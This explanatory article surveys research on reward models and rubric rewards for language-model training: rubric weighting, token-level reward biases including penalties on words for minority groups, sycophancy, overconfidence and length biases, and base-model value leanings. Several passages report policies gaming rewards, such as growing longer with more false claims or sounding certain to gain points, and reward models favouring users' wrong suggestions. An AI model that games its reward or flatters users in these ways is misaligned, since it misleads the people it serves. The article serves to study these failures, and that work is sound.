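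A stronger judge did not fix a separate problem with the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel models compared its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

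Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that one reason is how these rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that the answer left out something undesirable. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

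This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. They also compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so its overall preferences may partly reflect the panel models' own dislike of long answers. By the doctors' criteria in HealthBench, the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving throughout training. Whether one concludes that it got better or worse therefore depends on how much one trusts written criteria over an overall impression.

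One defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy is never trained on quite the same rubric twice. It checks whether the policy is overfitting to its judge by comparing the judge's scores with those of a stronger model from another family, but warns that the stronger model "is not ground truth". *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

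Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the policy learns. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, around when the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward kept rising.

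### The case for the newer rewards

People can read and change written criteria, which is an advantage over a network that only outputs a number. Moonshot could describe the likely side effect of its rule on hedging because the rule was written in plain words. Developers generally have to collect new preference data to change the priorities of an ordinary reward model, but with a rubric they can change a weight, as Gaebler and colleagues did to curb sycophancy. Rubrics also seem to make judges more accurate. With a rubric, judges of every size in Gunjal and colleagues' tests were better at picking out answers that medical practitioners had approved, and the smallest judges improved the most.

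A constitution on its own gives less control over the reward than a weighted rubric. Gaebler and colleagues note that even detailed principles leave considerable latitude in how to reward a particular behaviour or balance competing aims. For example, "be honest and kind" doesn't specify how a model should tell someone that their novel is dull.

Automatic checks leave less room for taste. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of anyone's opinions, and a model trained this way has no labeller to please. The check is still a proxy, since a model can guess the right answer or invent the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning for this reason. But these errors have little to do with what a reward model treats as good or fair, so the original argument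 applies to less of a model's training when its developer relies more on automatic checks. No such check can score an answer about abortion or advice on a failing marriage, so judges and reward models still have to score the answers in which values matter most.

### What developers disclose

The large developers do not publish the reward models behind their products, but they publish some information about what they want to reward. DeepSeek and Moonshot also describe their methods.

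| Developer | Disclosed about reward for open-ended answers | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The policy judges its own answers using rubrics and a small set of human annotations | In its account of the method: the rubrics, their weights and the number of annotations |
| Moonshot AI | Judge models apply several rubrics; Moonshot names the main values and gave core criteria for Kimi K2 | In its account of Kimi K2.5's rewards: the wording and weights of the rubrics |
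| Anthropic | A constitution for Claude | The reward models behind Claude |
| OpenAI | A specification of how its models should behave; some use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The reward models behind ChatGPT |
| Google | Research comparing the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Gemini | The reward models behind Gemini |

A company's published constitution describes its aims but not which answers score highest in training. The criteria that Gaebler and colleagues drew from Claude's constitution are their own reconstruction and are not evidence of how Anthropic trains Claude.

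In 2023 Interconnects called on OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers query its reward models. It guessed that companies had not done so because they either expected no demand or feared helping competitors copy their products. Researchers have instead mostly studied open reward models, which anyone can download and test on any prompt. Most published findings about reward models' leanings therefore come from systems that may differ considerably from those behind the most widely used assistants.

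## What do reward models turn out to reward?

Some researchers have studied open reward models by scoring every possible very short answer to find the highest and lowest ranked. Others have compared the scores of full answers that differ in one respect, such as length or agreement with the user. The better reward models usually score right answers higher than wrong ones, but they also reward features that few people would defend.

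### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In 2025, Christian and colleagues introduced exhaustive token search. A reward model gets its fixed vocabulary of tokens from its base model. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, which is few enough to try them all. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a prompt that calls for a one-word answer. The main one was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
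2. Give the reward model this prompt with a single token as the assistant's whole answer, and record the score.
3. Repeat this for every other token, including word fragments, foreign words, emoji and pieces of computer code.
4. Sort the tokens by score.

This gives a complete ranking for the prompt, so nobody has to guess which words to test. The method doesn't extend to longer answers, because there are already more than 16 billion possible answers of two Llama 3 tokens.

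Christian and colleagues ran the search on ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, as it stood in January 2025. Nine were in the top twenty and had 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion. The average score was about 17 for one model and −30 for another, so the researchers compared rankings rather than raw scores.

One developer built two of the ten reward models, one on Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.56, with "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" close behind. ("Sonder", coined in 2012, is the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.) The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, ahead of "LOVE" at 3.25, and also ranked "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" high. The two base models probably account for part of this difference.

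The lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them to slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness had more influence on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness on the Llama-based one, but the models' developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to check.

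Both models also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, below "jihadists". In the Gemma-based model, a plural noun for Black people scored about the same as "killers" and "massacres". Christian and colleagues think this is a side effect of the preference data. If words for minorities appear mainly in unsafe answers that labellers rejected, a reward model can learn to mark down the words themselves. Hate-speech filters similarly sometimes flag harmless sentences because they contain "Muslim" or "mosque".

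### The worst thing ever

The researchers repeated the search with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest". The rankings for "best" and "greatest" were very similar. With "worst", unpleasant words scored higher than pleasant ones, so the models were responding to the question rather than simply favouring pleasant words.

Some answers, however, scored similarly on the "best" and "worst" prompts. Non-committal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored high on both, while code scored low on both, as words for groups of people often did. When the researchers added each token's scores on the two prompts, "Jews" came last in the Gemma-based model, and "Africans", "Asians", "Hispanics", "whites" and "Germans" were all near the bottom.

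This makes the low scores look less like hostility, since "Jews" should score low as an answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" The Gemma-based model seems to penalise naming almost any group of people in answer to such a question. The Llama-based model's scores are harder to excuse, because its bottom twenty tokens on the combined score include six for gay people and none for straight people. Christian and colleagues consider a penalty harmful even if it applies to all groups equally, because a policy trained on it might avoid mentioning these groups where it would be natural to, which they call "linguistic erasure".

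They also found that, on the "greatest" prompt, scores in eight of the ten models rose more steeply with pleasantness among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones, so these models made finer distinctions among good answers than among bad ones. The researchers suggest that this may come from always asking labellers which answer is better and never which is worse. If so, it's unfortunate, because a reward model meant to prevent harm needs to tell bad answers apart.

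Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". This might be because pleasant words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how pleasant each word is. The effect was then statistically significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The evidence for a general bonus for common words is therefore mixed. Any such bonus would add to the effect of the KL penalty, which already keeps a policy close to its usual wording. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bonus may help explain why chatbots' answers so often sound generic.

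### How the rankings compare with people's

To compare the reward models' rankings with people's, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. The site uses Elo ratings to turn these choices into a single ranking. The data covered 7,530 items and about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. The researchers had the ten reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

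They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It takes every possible pair of items and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, with a range from 0.22 to 0.39. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.29 means that the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward models resembled each other considerably more than any of them resembled the website's users, with an average τ of 0.55 between two models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

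Agreement was weaker at the extremes. τ was 0.19 among the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics, for another. The table shows some of the largest disagreements, with ranks rounded to whole numbers.

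| Item | Rank among people | Average rank in the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Some of these gaps are less dramatic than they look. A rank of 320 still puts "Universe" in the top 5% of the list. The people and the models also had different tasks. Users of the site saw pictures, could ask for more context, and chose which of two items they ranked higher. Many may have taken "higher" to mean "more important", which would explain why gravity and breathing did so well. The reward models scored each item as an answer to a question about greatness, and "Electronics" would be a strange answer even from someone who values electronics highly.

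The users chose to visit the site, so they are also unlikely to represent the public, and they were not rewarded for answering honestly. Part of the human ranking is noise because some items appeared in very few comparisons. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195, but the rapper Mac Miller appeared in only six. There was no data on individual users, so nobody can tell how well a second group of people would have matched the first, which makes 0.29 hard to judge. The reward models would look much worse if two groups of people agreed on 90% of pairs than if they agreed on 70%.

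The result for "Black people" is harder to attribute to the task. The phrase ranked near the top of the human list but in the bottom eighth of the models' list, and similar words also scored low in the exhaustive search. However, this result is for a bare phrase, so it is weak evidence of how the models would score a paragraph about Black history.

### From single words to longer answers

To find out whether longer answers show the same patterns, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm other researchers had developed to find text that makes chatbots break their own rules. The search starts from a string such as "x x x" and uses the gradient of the score to propose replacements for individual tokens. It keeps the replacements that raise the score, or those that lower it when the aim is to find the worst answer. Unlike the exhaustive search, it can miss the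 best and worst answers.

The researchers ran the search on the Gemma-based model whose top token was "LOVE". Adding the asterisks that mark bold type raised the score of "LOVE" from 4.56 to 9.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap implies that about 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. When the researchers stopped asking for a single word, the highest-scoring string they found was a garbled passage about authentic love that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Answers saying that the question is subjective scored well for both the "best" and "worst" questions, and "Jews" again appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both.

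This search was a proof of concept on one model, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with people for longer answers. They also did not train a policy on any of the ten reward models. A policy would almost never produce these absurd, high-scoring strings by itself, so users may never see them.

Scores for single words may not predict scores for whole texts. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used a nearly identical one-word prompt on ten reward models to compare Standard American English with other dialects, including African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 points higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate". This advantage disappeared when Yang gave the models reasoning problems written in standard English or in AAVE, each with the same correct answer. Scores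 were slightly higher with the standard version for problems about algorithms, and slightly higher with the AAVE version for logic and planning.

The second test has its own weakness, because it compares scores on two different prompts, which have no common scale. It still gives a reason not to treat a table of a reward model's highest-scoring words as a summary of its values.

### Five biases in full answers

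In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on complete answers, mostly to questions with a known correct answer. This makes a bias easier to recognise, because a reward model that scores a wrong answer above a right one has made a mistake regardless of anyone's values. Three of the models came from the developer Skywork, including the one that led RewardBench 2, the successor to the RewardBench leaderboard, and one came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, scored 26% on RewardBench 2, while the other four scored between 70% and 89%.

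To test for length bias, the researchers paired each school mathematics problem with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the shorter correct ones 171. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

The overconfidence test compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". The sycophancy test added the user's own suggestion to the question and counted how often the reward model gave its top score to a wrong answer because the user had proposed it. This test used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so its errors could not have come from an inability to identify the right answer. The table gives the results.

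| Measure | DeBERTa | Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer beats wrong answer | 50% | 79% | 85% | 81% | 75% |
| Padded correct answer beats wrong answer | 84% | 68% | 71% | 56% | 68% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) | 9 | 31 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Wrong answer suggested by the user wins | 63% | 43% | 24% | 58% | 31% |

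The older DeBERTa model shows the familiar bias towards length. It could not tell short correct answers from wrong ones, but when the correct answers were padded, it chose them 84% of the time. The four newer models, by contrast, often scored a shorter wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, however, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, although some of those answers may have been better.

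The penalty for hedging was large. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the top-ranked Skywork model scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one 73% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher in less than 1% of cases. There were exceptions. Ai2's model, for example, usually favoured hedged wrong answers on one set of general-knowledge questions. But optimising a policy against most of these scores would strongly encourage confident wording, even in wrong answers.

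Even the best reward model in the sycophancy test gave its top score to the user's wrong suggestion on 24% of the questions it otherwise got right. Training a policy with such a reward model could make it more sycophantic. The test covers only agreement with the user on factual questions, not flattery or approval of a bad plan.

The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. In one test, the question named several possible answers in a sentence, and the researchers moved the correct one from first place to last. On mathematics questions, this changed the top Skywork model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Ai2 model's by 18. On two other sets of questions, the Skywork model's accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, and DeBERTa when it came last.

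The fifth bias was towards the writing style of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured how probable each answer was under each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. An answer that is unusually probable under one model presumably resembles that model's style. The average correlation between this measure and the reward was weak, around 0.1 in absolute value for every reward model. But all five reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

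This finding has the weakest support of the five, because the test did not control for the quality of the answers. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to answers resembling those of the older Llama 2 chat models, but those answers may have been worse. Fein and colleagues propose instead that reward models learn to favour familiar styles, because so much public preference data consists of text by a few families of models.

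### Biases nobody thought to test for

Fein and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model examines answers and their reward scores, then suggests features that the reward model might favour. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. The system keeps features that raise the reward but make the answer worse according to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then creates and tests variations on those features.

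They applied this to the same top-ranked Skywork model, using prompts on 20 topics. Seventeen candidate biases on seven topics survived the filtering, and ten held up on new prompts. The strangest was that answers to requests for a political opinion scored higher with three spaces between words instead of one. The search had started from one answer with a typing error and reached triple spacing through several rounds of variation.

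Other findings have more to do with values. When users asked about events that never happened, adding specific invented details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means 93% of people would prefer the answer with the invented details, but the judge preferred it only 16% of the time. When users wanted reassurance about a conspiracy theory, answers scored higher if they praised the user's vigilance as responsible scepticism. When users wanted help with common kinds of unethical behaviour, answers scored higher if they described the mistakes that usually get people caught.

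On the same unethical requests, this reward model also gave extra points for a checklist on reporting the behaviour to the police, so the evidence does not show that it favours wrongdoing. A tendency to reward specific, useful-sounding detail would explain both results and the invented events. This is only one interpretation, and another language model was the main judge of what counted as a "bias", although the researchers removed candidates that people would not find undesirable.

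Biases can also depend on the topic. Bulleted lists had little or no effect on the Skywork model's scores across a broad mixture of prompts, but they raised the score by 2.3 points when users asked for how-to guides, where many readers would want lists. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a similar search on another open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, which found possible preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. So the penalty for saying "I'm not entirely sure" may not apply to every expression of doubt.

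### What a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining the reward models. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, w·h. To find a direction in this space that stands for hedging, for example, they averaged h over many hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without hedging, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction p. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

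h′ = h − (p·h)p

The new score is then

w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p)

Here p·h measures how much hedging the answer contains, and w·p measures how much the reward model rewards or penalizes hedging. The correction subtracts their product and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. It works well if a bias lies mostly along one direction and that direction contains little other useful information.

The correction worked very well for hedging. It reduced the loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers from between 9 and 31 points to 2 points or less in every model. The corrected models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions they got right, and hedged answers higher on most questions they got wrong.

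The correction's effect on length bias varied by model. Ai2's model chose padded correct answers over wrong ones 76% of the time after the correction, up from 56%, but the top Skywork model improved only from 68% to 70%. DeBERTa lost its preference for padding, and its choices returned to chance level. Fein and colleagues also count answer order among the biases that the correction can handle, which seems generous. The correction nearly removed DeBERTa's very strong order bias in some tests, but it only reduced the top Skywork model's gap on mathematics questions from 24 points to 19.

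Correcting for length, order and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a test closer to actual use, each reward model chose from 64 answers to a mathematics problem. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

The correction did not reliably reduce sycophancy without side effects. In the Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, it reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong. On one set of reasoning questions, the model agreed with a wrong user 37% of the time before the correction and 16% after. But on questions that the model got wrong on its own, the rate at which it accepted a correct suggestion from the user also fell, from 57% to 17%. In Ai2's model, the correction increased agreement with wrong users on mathematics questions from 76% to 89%.

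The reason seems to be that these models represent harmful and helpful agreement similarly. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the models' internal representation, h, but in most of the reward models the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Similar classifiers separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly in the four newer models. Preference for a particular model's style was also spread over more than one direction in h, so Fein and colleagues do not expect a simple correction to fix it.

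Liu and colleagues also subtract directions of this kind, but they choose which ones to remove, and how strongly, for each new set of prompts. This should help with biases that appear only on some topics. Their edited reward model produced less wordy and less sycophantic policies.

Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the top Skywork reward model, subtracting points for every additional token. The answers became shorter. They also became more confident, and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The trained model could no longer gain points through length and apparently gained them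 by sounding certain, which the reward model also overrates.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removes a bias or moves it elsewhere, because the difference appears only in the answers a policy learns to give. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which had happened.

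## How much of a reward model's values comes from its base model?

One developer used the same preference data to train two reward models, a Gemma-based one that scored "LOVE" highest and a Llama-based one that scored "freedom" highest. Across all ten reward models in the exhaustive token search, the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variance in how differently any two of them ranked the tokens. Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models differ systematically in their values, and traced the difference to the base models.

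### Agency and communion

Psychologists often divide human motives into agency and communion. Agency is pursuing individual goals, and words for it include "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion is forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Christian and colleagues took their words from a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated to measure both motives in ordinary writing. They also used the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

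The same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, scored these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The wording varied ("greatest" or "most good", "ever" or "in the world") so that the result could not depend on one phrasing.

On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, as expected if the rankings reflect a valuation and not just a tendency to rank certain words highly whatever the prompt. The families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks in both families followed bell curves of equal width, a random rank from the family that ranked a category higher on average would be higher than a random rank from the other family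 about 61% of the time.

The difference is easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which most affect a policy during training. The table gives averages for each family, using only tokens in both vocabularies.

| Top ten answers | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Number of communion words | 5 | 3.67 |
| Number of agency words | 0 | 2.33 |
| Average position of communion words | 2.88 | 3.75 |
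| Average position of agency words | none in top ten | 6.67 |

Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, and ranked the communion words higher. The finding is about how the families compare, so it doesn't mean that Llama-based reward models generally score freedom above love.

The moral-foundations results are less consistent. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. Llama-based models also ranked authority words higher as answers to "What is the worst thing ever?", which is odd if they value authority more. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the scores may partly reflect how familiar or fitting the words are to each model family,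 whatever the question.

Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion, so differences between the two families could be partly due to size. The ten models also come from only five developers.

### Reading a reward from two language models

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues measured how likely the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and this reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, before instruction tuning, showed the same pattern.

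The researchers then treated the difference between the two language models as a reward in its own right. The formula for the best policy takes a starting model and a reward and gives the trained model. It also works backwards. Given a starting model π₁ and a finished model π₂, the reward that would turn one into the other is

r(x, A) = β · log(π₂(A | x) / π₁(A | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect how answers to the same prompt rank. DPO's implicit reward has the same form. As long as both models give every answer some probability, the formula gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though Llama wasn't made by training Gemma.

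In practice, the raw log-ratio gives too much importance to answers that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives a fragment of code a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁸. The log-ratio is 9.2. A real word that rises from a probability of 0.1 in Gemma to 0.4 in Llama has a log-ratio of only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the probability under Gemma and q for the probability under Llama, the weighted score is

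½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The real word now scores 0.35 and the code fragment less than 0.0000001. Swapping the two models only reverses the ranking. The weighted score picks out the differences that would show up in the models' answers, though it is no longer exactly the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with ten words for authority, including "obedience" and "duty". They compared the copy with the original using eight candidate formulas. The weighted score recovered all ten words when the prompts had the same format as in training. One other formula did equally well across the tests, but swapping the models did not simply reverse its ranking.

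For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 shared tokens, meaning that it most distinguishes Llama from Gemma. "Love" came second from last, above only the asterisks that mark bold type. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the reward models.

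The comparison used one prompt, though, and counted only the first token of an answer. Some of the other tokens that leaned towards Llama, such as "Friend" and "Har" (possibly the start of "Harmony"), don't fit the pattern because they would count as communion words. The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" is therefore better supported than any general claim about the two families' answers.

### Training on identical data

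The ten public reward models differ in training data and method as well as in base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary on the prompt about the greatest thing ever.

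In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, then stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The preference data evidently pushed the models towards some balance between their starting points, but 77,000 comparisons did not bring both models to it.

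More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. About 100,000 comparisons closed most of the gap. That is not a large number by commercial standards. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on roughly 200,000 or more, although pairs from the same ranking overlap. A commercial developer could therefore have enough data to remove such a difference, at least in models this small. But closing the gap shows only that the two reward models agree with each other, and both could still differ from the people whose choices they were trained on.

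The result also depends on the base models. When the researchers added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reward model built on it favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the others did not shrink during the Skywork training and may have grown. Some gap remained even after 106,000 comparisons. However, its highest-scoring tokens have little apparent connection to warmth. At the end of training they included "Create", "Learning" and "ERCHANTABILITY", a piece of a word common in software licences. The communion result describes where the words on a list typically rank, so the tokens at the top of the ranking can be quite different.

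A public pair of reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. This appears to be the same pair that scored "LOVE" and "freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues caution that the pair's developers used an unusual method. The developers kept the part of the base model that predicts text and added a penalty to preserve its ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings. Nobody has tested how much of the gap comes from this method, so the same number of comparisons might still close the gap between ordinary reward models.

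The in-house training may also have helped the base model's leaning persist. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the leaning, or remove it with less data. The researchers also started every reward model from an instruction-tuned model, which Meta, Google or Alibaba had already trained to be an assistant. Nobody in this study trained a reward model directly from a model that had only been pretrained, so the evidence that the leaning goes back to pretraining comes from the word probabilities.

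### Whole answers

Christian and colleagues write that the bias produces meaningful differences in the behaviour of trained language models, but their evidence is the list of top-scoring tokens, and they did not train a policy on these reward models. It is still unknown whether a policy trained on a Llama-based reward model would give more individualistic advice about, say, a job offer in another city.

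Other research shows that the base model affects how reward models score complete answers, though not along these two dimensions. Two of the 8-billion-parameter reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained with the same procedure on different base models. The one built on Qwen3 was less sycophantic than the one built on Llama 3.1, but worse at matching confidence to accuracy. To measure the latter, the researchers attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the label that scored best correlated with correctness. The correlation was 0.18 for the Qwen-based model and 0.35 for the Llama-based one.

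Even chance differences in pretraining can change which answers a reward model picks. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they were trained on. They then made five reward models from each copy. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. But when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. Reward models from the same copy agreed more often.

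This disagreement grew when the researchers trained policies with reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty, because each policy became closely fitted to its own reward model. So a base model's quirks can pass through a reward model into the full answers a policy writes. These quirks concerned the quality of summaries and replies, and the models were small and are now old. Differences in random seed can't explain the contrast between Llama and Gemma, which holds across several versions and sizes of each.

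### Does the difference last in the policy?

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar persistence in policies, using an unrelated test. The scenarios come from a psychology experiment on politeness. In one, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the language model the expert's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks what the expert would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not terrible".

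A mathematical model of polite speech turns these choices into weights on competing goals. The value of a remark is

U = w₁ · (information) + w₂ · (kindness) + w₃ · (self-presentation)

Information is how well the listener can infer the speaker's true opinion, kindness is how good the remark makes the listener's work seem, and self-presentation is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The probability of choosing a remark rises exponentially with U. The researchers fitted the weights to each language model's choices.

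Murthy and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct throughout preference training, with two datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness, as their contents would suggest. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower weight on self-presentation than Llama, whichever dataset or algorithm was used. They suggest that the choice of base model may matter more than the feedback data or algorithm.

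The exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that the models projected, which was about the same in every PPO run but still differed between the two families with DPO. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. Sharing a reward model may have made the policies more alike on this measure, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Training also lasted only one pass through the preference data.

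These results concern leanings that a policy keeps from its own starting point, so they support the general idea that leanings persist but do not confirm that reward models pass them on. The two studies' findings about Qwen's leaning also conflict. The Qwen-based reward model strongly favoured words for relationships, but Qwen as a policy put slightly less weight on kindness than Llama did. The studies used different sizes of Qwen and measured different things, but the mismatch is a reason not to call one model family warm and another individualistic based on a single test.

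### Evidence that later training matters more

No one seems to have directly replicated the agency and communion result yet, but several studies suggest that a base model is a weak predictor of the values of the assistant built from it.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared assistants made from the same base model in different ways. It recorded which moral verdicts and factual claims each assistant abandoned when a user pushed back. The best predictor of which ones an assistant abandoned was its own checkpoint after DPO. An assistant made from the same base in another way was a much worse predictor, and the base model was the worst.

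*Where do LLM values come from?* followed Olmo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2, through every stage of its training. The researchers ranked 265 values by how strongly the model expressed them in its answers to about 44,000 questions, each of which set two values against each other. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and little during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. In many models, such rankings largely follow how readily the model refuses requests, so some of the change probably reflects safety training more than a broad shift in values.

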